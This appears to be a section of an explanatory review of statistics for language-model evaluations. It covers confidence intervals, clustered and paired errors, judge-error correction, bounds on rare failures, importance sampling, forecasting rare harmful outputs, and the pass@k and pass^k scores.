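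In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured ρ for 16 models on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems. They ran each model five times per problem with each of two prompts, mostly at a temperature of 0.3. On average, 80% of the problems gave the same result on all five runs. The median ρ was 0.744, so 495 runs gave as much information as about 124 independent problems, and unlimited runs would have raised that to only about 133. For the median model, unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by 14% compared with running each problem once. Pooled intervals were half as wide as they should have been for conclusions about new problems, and twice as wide as necessary for conclusions about those 99.

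Repeated runs help much more in Miller's example with evenly spread success probabilities. There ρ is 1/3, so two runs per question cut the variance by a third, six cut it by five-ninths, and unlimited runs would triple the effective sample size. Real values of ρ will fall both between and outside these cases. Zhou and colleagues point out that a higher temperature, or more problems of middling difficulty, would lower ρ.

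They also work out how to divide a budget between new problems and repeated runs. If a new problem costs c_p and a run costs c_g, the variance is lowest when K, the number of runs per problem, is the square root of (V_within × c_p) / (V_between × c_g). With their measurements, repeating runs becomes worthwhile once a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs per problem would be best if it cost 88 times as much. On this benchmark, though, they see estimating ρ as a better reason to repeat a test than improving precision, and two or three runs per question give a usable estimate.

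### Related questions

Reading tests often include several questions about one passage, and multilingual tests include the same question in many languages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong, so five such questions provide less information about its error rate than five unrelated ones.

The *clustered standard error*, which Miller borrowed from the social sciences, allows for this. The evaluator subtracts the overall score from the score on each question, adds up the differences within each group and squares each group's total. The evaluator then adds up the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of questions. Suppose 100 questions cover 20 passages, five to a passage, and a system gets every question wrong on two passages and every other question right, for an overall score of 0.9. Each of the two failed passages contributes (5 ×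 −0.9)² = 20.25, and each of the other 18 contributes (5 × 0.1)² = 0.25. The squares add up to 45, and dividing the square root by 100 gives a standard error of 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points. The ordinary formula would give 3 points, even though the test is only as precise as one with 20 unrelated questions.

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic's models on three tests. On DROP, a reading test, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44. The corresponding figures were 1.62 and 0.86 on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, and 0.51 and 0.46 on RACE-H, another reading test.

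Clustered standard errors become unreliable when there are few groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used mathematics problems generated from templates and repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems for one small model. When each problem came from a different template, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points. When ten templates supplied ten problems each, it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, a method closely related to clustered standard errors, raised this to 85%, which is still below 95% because ten templates are too few to show how much templates in general differ.

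Qiu estimates the correlation within groups from earlier results and widens the ordinary interval accordingly. With a correlation of 0.74 and ten problems per template, the interval becomes 2.77 times as wide, the square root of 1 + 9 × 0.74. This raised coverage on the tests with few templates or few code repositories to between 93% and 98% when the score was an average over runs. When the score was the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, coverage was as low as 76%.

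### Comparing two systems on the same questions

When two systems answer the same questions, their scores rise and fall together, because a draw of easy questions helps both. Subtracting one score from the other on each question removes much of this shared variation. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two scores' variances minus twice their covariance, so a higher correlation between the scores gives a more precise estimate of the difference. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular tests.

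Suppose an old version of a model gets 81 of 100 questions right and a new version gets 90. If the evaluator treats the scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 0.81 × 0.19 / 100 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 100, or 4.9 points. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from −0.7 to 18.7 points, so the versions may be equally good. Now suppose the evaluator compares the results question by question. Only the new version was right on ten questions, only the old version was right on one, and both were right or both were wrong on the other 89. The variance of the differences is 0.11 − 0.09² = 0.102, which gives a standard error of 3.2 points. The interval now runs from 2.7 to 15.3 points, which is good evidence of an improvement.

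Pairing also makes repeated runs more useful, because it removes the variation from shared question difficulty and leaves chance differences between runs as a larger part of the remainder. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that variation between runs usually exceeded variation between questions in the paired differences, at least at temperatures of 0.7 to 1. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, he puts the smallest statistically significant difference at about 11 points for unpaired single runs. Pairing or averaging over many runs alone lowers it to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. These results are consistent with the 14% limit from Zhou and colleagues, which applies to the score of one model.

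Even with pairing, a modest test often can't rank similar systems. Zhou and colleagues ordered their 16 models by score and found that 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs were statistically indistinguishable. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs. In one plausible case, about 970 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference.

### Intervals from small tests

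The rule of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that many specialized tests are too small for this approximation. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each one, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Coverage was worse on smaller tests, and bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the test's own results, also fell short.

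These are averages over all accuracies, and the approximation does much worse for systems that rarely fail. If a system has a true error rate of 5% and the test has 20 questions, direct calculation shows that the 95% interval contains the true rate only 64% of the time. Most of the intervals that miss the true rate come from tests on which the system makes no errors, which happens 36% of the time. The estimated standard error is then the square root of 1 × 0 / 20, which is zero, so the interval for the error rate runs from 0% to 0%.

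Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The ordinary interval uses a standard error calculated from the observed score. The Wilson interval contains every possible true accuracy q that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from q. If a system answers all n questions correctly, the Wilson interval's lower bound is n / (n + 3.84), which is 83.9% for 20 questions.

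| Result | Normal interval for the error rate | Wilson interval for the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 errors in 100 questions | 4.1% to 15.9% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 1 error in 20 questions | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| No errors in 20 questions | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% |

The Bayesian interval starts by assuming that all accuracies between 0 and 1 are equally plausible. After s right and f wrong answers, the accuracy follows a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, and the interval contains its middle 95%. In the three cases above, the interval's limits are within half a point of Wilson's. The main simulation gives this method a slight advantage because it draws the true accuracies from the distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were sometimes wider than necessary, but their coverage was generally still at least as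 good as that of normal intervals.

Later work supports the criticism but differs on the best replacement. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the coverage of normal intervals was consistently below the 95% target. Wilson intervals were mostly within 2.5 points of the target, but their coverage fell to 89% with 11 questions and a true accuracy of 95%. The paper prefers the slightly wider Agresti–Coull interval, whose coverage never fell below 92.5%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) got its best results on right-or-wrong scores with Wilson intervals and a Bayesian variant, and chose Wilson as its default.

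Wang still considers the normal approximation adequate above about 100 questions. For a system that fails 10% of the time, the choice of method makes little difference to the interval. But a system with a true error rate of 1% has a 37% chance of making no errors in 100 questions, and the normal interval then has zero width again (the next section covers bounds after zero failures).

Treating dependent results as independent is usually a worse mistake than choosing the wrong formula. Zhou and colleagues found that pooled intervals were half the proper width even though they were Wilson intervals. In Qiu's experiment, ignoring the templates reduced coverage from a nominal 95% to 51%. With the same number of questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that the normal approximation reduced coverage by only 2.5 points. The two problems combine when a test is small and its questions are grouped. In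 simulations of such tests, Bowyer and colleagues found that a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the groups gave the right coverage, while ordinary and clustered standard errors did not.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

The calculations so far treat the grader's verdicts as true, but any grader can be wrong, including a language model used as a "judge". Let t be the true-positive rate, the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and let f be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the true accuracy is a, the measured accuracy is

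measured accuracy = t × a + f × (1 − a).

Suppose the grader accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. For a system with a true accuracy of 90%, the measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 87.5%, so the error rate appears to be 12.5% instead of 10%. Solving the equation for a gives the correction:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − f) / (t − f).

Here the estimator gives (0.875 − 0.2) / 0.75 = 0.9. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges.

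The bias becomes more serious as systems improve, because more of their answers are correct and the grader has more chances to reject a correct one. With the same grader, a system that actually fails 1% of the time would appear to fail 5.75% of the time, and most of those apparent failures would be grader errors.

Correcting the bias makes the estimate less precise. In the 90% example with 100 questions and one run each, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 3.3 points, and dividing by t − f = 0.75 raises it to 4.4 points. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when t − f is small, meaning the judge accepts wrong answers nearly as often as right ones.

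Evaluators must also estimate t and f, which they do by having people label a calibration set of answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. In the calibration set, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If a judge with these rates graded a system with 90% accuracy, uncertainty about t alone would contribute about 4.3 percentage points to the standard error, where contributions combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Having the system answer more questions would not reduce this contribution.

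Very small calibration sets can produce impossible estimates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often models recommend items that are not in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the calibration set contained only three such items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

*Bias and Uncertainty* also considers PPI++, which avoids dividing by t − f. It starts from the average human verdict on the calibration set and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's averages on the full test and the calibration set. Suppose people accept 88% of the calibration answers, while the judge accepts 85% of them and 87% of the answers on the full test. The simplest version gives 88 + (87 − 85) = 90%. PPI++ multiplies the adjustment by a factor chosen to minimize the variance, so a poor judge has less influence on the result.

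However, PPI++ needs human labels for each model under test. An evaluator can reuse estimates of t and f for other models, but only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on their answers. This assumption would fail if the judge marked wrong answers as correct more often when they were fluent, because its false-positive rate would then be higher for a more fluent model.

Judges also differ in how generously they score, which adds to the variance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that additional questions cannot reduce this part of the variance. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), with one judge and one answer per question, differences between judges made up more than 94% of the variance of the overall score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Scores varied more between questions than between judges, but the variation between questions averages out over the test, while a single judge's leniency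 affects every score.

Prompt wording and temperature can have the same effect. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses simulations to show that ordinary confidence intervals that ignore these choices contain the true value less often as the number of questions grows, because they narrow around a value that depends on one prompt and judge. To include this variation in the standard error, the evaluator has to repeat the test with several prompts and judges.

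## Putting an upper bound on rare errors

If a system makes no errors in a test, a high error rate is implausible, but the rate may still be above zero. An evaluator can calculate how high the rate could plausibly be, and how many error-free trials would bring that upper bound below a chosen target.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has an error rate of p, and an evaluator draws n questions independently and runs each one once. The system answers each question correctly with probability 1 − p, and all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The evaluator looks for the error rate at which such a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

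(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

By the rule of three, a system that makes no errors in 300 trials has an upper bound on its error rate of about 3/300, or 1%, at a 95% confidence level. The 95% means that if a system's error rate is 1% or more, at most about 5% of 300-trial tests will have no errors. It is not the probability that this particular system has an error rate below 1%, which also depends on how plausible such a low rate was before the test.

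| Error rate to rule out | Error-free trials needed (95% confidence) | Error-free trials needed (99% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.001% ("five nines" of accuracy) | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Even a good system will often fail such a test. A system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the target in the second row, would complete 2,995 trials without an error only 22% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need an error rate of about 0.0017%, nearly 60 times lower than the 0.1% target.

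If some errors occur, the evaluator can use the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound. With k errors in n trials, this is the value of p at which k or fewer errors would occur 5% of the time:

sum over j from 0 to k of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j) = 0.05,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j trials out of n. With k = 0 this is the first equation again. For low error rates, the solution is close to a constant divided by n.

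| Errors seen | Upper bound (95% confidence) | Trials needed to rule out 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | about 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | about 10,500 |
| 10 | 17.0 / n | about 17,000 |

The evaluator has to fix the number of trials beforehand. If they plan 3,000 trials, see one error and extend the test to 4,700 in the hope of seeing no more, the system gets a second chance to pass. A system with an error rate of 0.1% would then pass nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%.

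### What the bound assumes

Multiplying the probabilities of the trials is correct only if the trials are independent. Suppose an evaluator runs three questions 100 times each and sees no errors in 300 runs. System A, which always fails on the same tenth of questions, would pass this test 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), although its error rate is 10%, ten times the supposed bound of 1%. It would almost never answer 300 different questions without an error. When runs repeat the same questions, n should be close to the effective sample size, which is only three for System A on three questions.

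The bound also applies only to the population the questions were drawn from, which should match the operational profile. If the test omits a kind of input that makes up 5% of actual use, the error rate could still be just over 5% after 3,000 trials without an error.

An inaccurate grader can make the error rate look lower or higher than it is. If it misses a fifth of wrong answers at random, 3,000 clean trials give a bound of 0.125% instead of 0.1%. If it accepts every instance of some kind of error, perhaps because a reference answer is wrong, the trials put no bound on that kind of error. If it rejects some right answers, even a perfect system will rarely get through 3,000 trials without an apparent error.

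Finally, the system has to stay the same. Strictly, the count restarts at zero whenever the model version, prompt or search tool changes. Even a repair restarts it, because a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it fixes, as *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out. Repeating a test until the system passes also weakens the evidence. Suppose a developer keeps making changes and rerunning a 300-trial test until one run has no errors. If the changes do nothing and the error rate stays at 1%, the system has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

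### Why testing cannot establish ultra-high reliability

Some ordinary software has to meet far stricter targets. The most often quoted target for civil airliners is fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour, or one per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini do not think this unreasonable, because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has several critical systems.

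*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a NASA paper, calculates how long it would take to test such software. The target was a failure probability of 10^−9 in a ten-hour mission, or one failure every 10^10 hours on average. At that rate, a single copy would take about 1.14 million years to fail once, and 10,000 copies tested in parallel would take 114 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating the target with 95% confidence would require testing for three times as long without a failure.

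They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the trend in failure probability. In a program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to show up.

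The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version failed on one input in a million, independently of the others, two or more would fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when the researchers Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than independence predicts. Rarer joint failures could go undetected in any practical test. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing will probably show no joint failures, and an engineer who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

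Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics. They consider an observer who has no prior opinion about the failure rate and has watched a system run for t0 hours without failing. For this observer,

probability of no failure in the next t hours = t0 / (t0 + t).

The system therefore has an even chance of running for as long again without failing. Counting trials instead of hours, 3,000 clean trials give a 91% chance of 300 more, a 50% chance of 3,000 more and a 1% chance of 300,000 more. Justifying a much stronger claim requires good reason to have trusted the system before the test. A development method's record provides only modest support for such trust. If the method succeeded in all of n earlier projects, an observer with no prior opinion should put its chance of success in the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 91% after nine projects.

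Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, look back at two opposite replies to this argument. Some practitioners concluded that nobody should demand failure probabilities for design faults, and called for better engineering practices without numbers. Others used the argument to defend the existing rules for aircraft software. They argued that the rules were right not to require a demonstration of these probabilities, since nobody could provide one. Littlewood and Strigini reject both replies, because engineers can't say which practices give more assurance without comparing how likely failures are under each.

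They also deny having set a universal limit, although later authors often credited them with a limit of 10^−4 or 10^−5 failures per demand. In their view, the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. Cheaper computers had already shifted it by making very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt in such tests is whether the test software and the grader can be trusted.

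Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their target needs only 1.3 years of testing. Language models partly fit this exception because an operator can run many copies at once, so money and grading matter more than time. At a hypothetical price of one cent per run, the 300,000 trials for five nines would cost $3,000, but a person who spent one minute grading each answer would need 5,000 hours. Bounding the error rate at one in a billion would take three billion runs, or $30 million.

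### Importance sampling

When errors are rare, nearly every trial in an ordinary test is a success that adds little information. Importance sampling tests more of the inputs on which the system is likely to fail, then corrects the result for this oversampling.

Suppose that 1% of a system's inputs contain a particular fraction, and that the system fails on 10% of these and never on the others. Its error rate is 0.1%. In 10,000 ordinary trials, the evaluator would see about ten failures, and the standard error would be 0.032 percentage points, almost a third of the estimate. Now suppose the evaluator runs 10,000 trials in which half the inputs contain the fraction. About 500 of those 5,000 inputs produce failures. Because the test includes such inputs 50 times as often as actual use does, the evaluator counts each failure as a fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is (500 / 50) / 10,000, again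 0.1%, but the standard error is now 0.0044 percentage points. Ordinary sampling would need about 53 times as many trials to match it.

In general, if P(z) is the probability of input z in the population and Q(z) its probability in the test, then

estimated error rate = (1/N) × sum over the N trials of f(z) × P(z) / Q(z),

where f(z) is 1 if the trial failed and 0 if it did not. The estimate is correct on average for any choice of Q that gives every input on which the system can fail some chance of appearing. Its precision depends on how well Q matches the failures. If the system in the example also failed on one in 10,000 of the other inputs, the advantage would shrink from 53 times to about five. Each of those failures would count 99 times as much as a failure on the fraction, so the estimate would depend heavily on how many of them happened to occur.

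### Learning where a model fails

An evaluator rarely knows in advance which inputs cause failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, developed a way to find them during the test. They used nine templates for school mathematics problems, based on the well-known GSM8K set. In one template, a person sees a fish with remoras attached and has to work out the remoras' combined length as a percentage of the fish's. The name, the kind of fish and the numbers are placeholders, and filling them in every possible way gives about 100,000 problems per template.

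They tested three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting. For each problem, they took the most frequent answer among K runs, with K between 4 and 24. A failure therefore means that the most frequent answer was wrong or tied with another, not that a single run was wrong.

The failures were heavily concentrated in certain kinds of problems. On a template about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from problems in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. In one example, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On a recipe template, 86% of Qwen's failures involved a ratio with a single cup of water, which led the model to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily.

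To find such values automatically, Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, an existing technique for estimating the probability of rare events. It works as follows:

1. Start with a distribution Q in which all values of each placeholder are equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of problems from Q, run the model and keep the problems on which it fails. If there are none, leave Q unchanged and draw another batch.
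3. Weight each failure by P/Q, so that values do not look more dangerous merely because Q already favours them.
4. For each placeholder, calculate what share of the weighted failures has each value.
5. Form the new Q from 10% of these shares and 90% of the old Q, which keeps one unlucky batch from changing it too much.
6. After ten rounds, mix in some of the original even distribution. With a mixture of 10%, no failure can have a weight above ten.
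7. Estimate the error rate by importance sampling from the final Q, reusing the earlier draws.

Suppose the fraction of blue balls had ten possible values and 2/7 accounted for 82% of the weighted failures in every round. The probability of 2/7 in Q would rise from 10% to 17% after one round and to 57% after ten.

For Gemini on one template, with K = 16, ordinary sampling needed 156 times as many problems to produce an equally narrow confidence interval. The next-largest improvement for any model and template was 17-fold, most were between one- and fivefold, and Gemini gained almost nothing on another template. These are ratios of problems, not runs, and with K = 16 both methods use 16 runs per problem.

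The improvement usually grew with K, because voting removes random errors and leaves the systematic ones. Kim and colleagues scored how concentrated the failures were, with 0 meaning that they were spread evenly over a placeholder's values. On the recipe template, Qwen's highest score rose from 0.75 with 4 votes to 0.80 with 8 and 0.94 with 16, while its failure rate fell from 0.30% to 0.07% and 0.02%. The same pattern explains why Gemini's gain on that template was only 1.1 times with 4 votes but 2.8 times with 8. Kim and colleagues accept that the method may help less with single runs, whose errors are more scattered.

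Three templates have an estimate for every model at K = 16.

| Template | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | gpt-oss-20b (low) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and remoras | 0.061% | 0.025% | 0.033% |
| Rolling dice | 7.2% | 2.6% | 0.34% |
| Popping popcorn | 4.5% | 0.37% | 2.6% |

On the fish template, all three models are more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen fails 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b. Any given model would probably make no errors on a test of 1,000 problems. The ranking of the models depends on the kind of problem, since Gemini does much better than gpt-oss-20b on the dice template and much worse on the popcorn template.

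To save money, Kim and colleagues ran each model between 16 and 40 times on every problem and then drew all their samples from these stored answers. This let them check their intervals against a known result, but the intervals describe only the stored answers, and fresh runs would vary somewhat more. The difference is clearest where a model never failed. Kim and colleagues give an upper bound of 0.00053% at 99% confidence, based on a million draws. If they had instead taken one fresh vote on each of the roughly 100,000 problems and seen no failures, the bound would have been about ten times as high.

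The method also needs at least one observed failure to learn from. With 8 votes, gpt-oss-20b had no failures on four of the nine templates and Gemini had none on five, which left only the exact binomial bound. A more serious problem is that the method can find one cause of failure and miss another. Suppose a model always fails on one input in 100,000. An ordinary sample of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of including that input, and the chance is lower once Q has shifted towards another cause. If the input is never sampled, the estimate leaves it out, and the confidence interval does not reflect the omission because its width depends only on the failures that occurred. Whatever Q is used, the method cannot detect errors on problems that the templates cannot produce.

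### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. They start from the observation that a query can have a small probability of producing a bad output even if it has never produced one, and that these probabilities add up over many queries. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

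Their method estimates the failure probability of every query in a test, then estimates how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows. For each of the ten worst queries, it calculates the score −ln(−ln p), where p is the failure probability. It then fits a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and extends the line to larger numbers of queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line, but only for certain distributions.

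Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst 1% each have a failure probability p of at least 0.01%, and the worst query has a failure probability of 0.1%. Between these two levels, queries become ten times rarer and −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If −ln p keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in rarity, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a failure probability of about 0.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 2%.

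Jones and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's models with up to 100,000 generated queries per topic, all asking for dangerous information that the models should refuse to give. In most experiments they read the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model's token probabilities, which takes much less compute than sampling. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the failure probability of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they predicted the worst of 90,000 from 900. Some misses were large enough to bring the average error over all settings to a factor of about 50. The predictions were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

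In a more realistic experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query's failure probability would exceed one half.

These results support rough warnings more than firm bounds. The line is fitted to ten points, so another test set can give a quite different forecast, and the true trend may bend beyond the last point. The largest deployments checked were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas popular models receive billions of queries. The method also assumes that future queries resemble the tested ones, and attackers who adapt to the model's refusals will violate that assumption. Finally, it assumes that failure probabilities rise gradually from one query to the next. If a system always failed on one question in 100,000 and never on the others,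 the ten worst questions in a small test would probably all have a failure probability of zero, leaving no trend to extend.

### Running the same prompts many times

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran a small set of prompts repeatedly, as engineers stress electronic parts to make weak ones fail sooner. He gave four models 90 prompts from the safety test AIR-BENCH, first with three runs per prompt at temperature zero, then with 100 runs at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. A fifth model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers.

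With three runs per prompt, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and gpt-oss-20b scored 0.989. With 100 runs at temperature zero, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that tests with few runs hide large differences in reliability, but the extra runs cannot by themselves explain such a drop, because they make an average more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. Under the first test's scoring rules, Gemma's answers in the 100-run test would still earn only about 0.88, so some other difference between the two tests must account for much of the gap.

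The comparison also depends on what counts as a failure. If only harmful answers count, Gemma fails 4.3 times as often as gpt-oss-20b. The ratio rises to 11.4 if answers that neither help nor clearly refuse also count. It falls to 2.5 if gibberish counts too, because only gpt-oss-20b produced any.

Repeating a prompt can reveal occasional failures. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 97% chance of passing all of three runs, but only a 37% chance of passing all of 100. These figures assume that the runs are independent, which Broadwater treats as an approximation and may not be true at temperature zero. Even if the runs are independent, 100 runs without a failure only limit the failure probability of that one prompt to about 3%.

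## Scores for repeated runs: pass@k, pass^k and consistency

An evaluator who runs each question several times can report more than an average. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs on a question succeeds, and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. If the runs are independent and question i has the per-question success probability p_i, then

pass@k for question i = 1 − (1 − p_i)^k

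pass^k for question i = p_i^k.

The score for a whole test is the average over its questions. With k = 1, both scores equal ordinary accuracy.

System A always fails on the same tenth of questions and always passes the rest, so its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 0.90. System B fails one time in ten on every question, so its pass@5 is 1 − 0.1^5 = 0.99999 and its pass^5 is 0.9^5 = 0.59. Every other system with a 10% error rate falls between these two on both scores.

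The evaluator has to calculate each question's score before averaging. Both systems have an average success rate of 0.9, so averaging first and then raising the result to the fifth power gives 0.59 for System A as well. That method assumes that all questions are equally hard.

### Estimating the scores from a set of runs

In practice, the evaluator knows only that c out of n runs on a question succeeded. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, gave an estimator of pass@k that is correct on average. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k and gave the matching estimator:

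estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose a set of k runs from the n runs, so k can't exceed n. The first formula gives the share of those sets that contain at least one success, and the second gives the share that contain only successes. Suppose 7 of 10 runs succeed and k = 3. There are 120 possible sets of three runs. Only one consists of the three failures, so the estimated pass@3 is 119/120, or 0.992. Thirty-five sets contain only successes, so the estimated pass^3 is 35/120, or 0.292.

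Substituting the observed success rate into the definitions gives biased estimates, as Chen and colleagues show for pass@k. On average, the estimate is too low for pass@k and too high for pass^k. With the observed rate of 0.7, substitution gives 0.973 for pass@k and 0.343 for pass^k. To see the bias, take a question with a p_i of 0.5, two runs and k = 2, so that the true pass^2 is 0.25. Both runs succeed a quarter of the time, and exactly one succeeds half of the time. Substitution gives 1 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, for an average of 0.375. The unbiased estimator gives 1 and 0, for an average of 0.25.

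The bias shrinks slowly as the number of runs grows. With 20 runs per question, the tempting method would still put System B's pass^5 at about 0.62 on average instead of 0.59. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, defines a pass^k score by this method, though it also cites the unbiased estimator.

Both estimators also require that no run affects the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this holds only if earlier runs leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. If an agent cancels an order on its first run, the evaluator has to restore the order before the second.

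Together, the two scores show how many tasks an agent solves always, sometimes or never. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage data analysis, gave the model GLM-5.3-Flash three attempts at each task. On one group of 48 tasks, its pass^3 was 0.312 and its pass@3 was 0.542, so it solved 15 tasks on every attempt, 11 on only some attempts and 22 on none. On another group of 18 tasks, both scores were zero.

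### Which decision each score serves

Pass@k is useful when somebody can tell which samples succeeded. Chen and colleagues describe it as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best of k samples. One version of Codex solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with a single sample per problem, and 77.5% when at least one of 100 samples had to pass the tests. When the software chose one of the 100 by highest average token log-probability, without running the tests, it solved only 44.5%, which is the score an operator without a good check would have got.

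Pass@k also does not measure the harm that failed attempts cause. That is reasonable for a program that nobody has installed yet, but an agent that refunds the wrong customer on its first run and the right one on its second still counts as a success under pass@2. Pass@k is the right measure for attempts to get past a model's safeguards, because an attacker needs only one success.

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where every run affects a customer. In their benchmark, an agent talks to a customer played by a language model, looks up and changes records with software tools, and must follow the company's written policy. A program then checks whether the final database matches the only correct outcome and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded on about 61% of single runs on the retail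 tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been 2% if every task had had the same 61% chance of success, and 61% if the agent had always succeeded on the same tasks, so its errors were partly random and partly systematic.

Pass^k describes repeated runs on the same question, as when many customers make the same request. A user who asks five different questions has a 59% chance of getting five right answers with either system, even though System A's pass^5 is 0.90.

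### Why pass@k keeps rising

A higher k can only raise pass@k, because every extra run is another chance to succeed. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured how fast it rises and found that a simple curve often fitted:

−ln(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b),

where a and b are positive constants. When pass@k is close to 1, the left side is nearly the share of questions still unsolved. Some combinations of model and test did not fit well. On a logarithmic scale, the curves of models from the same family had similar slopes and differed mainly in their horizontal position, so a weaker model needed roughly a fixed multiple of the stronger model's samples.

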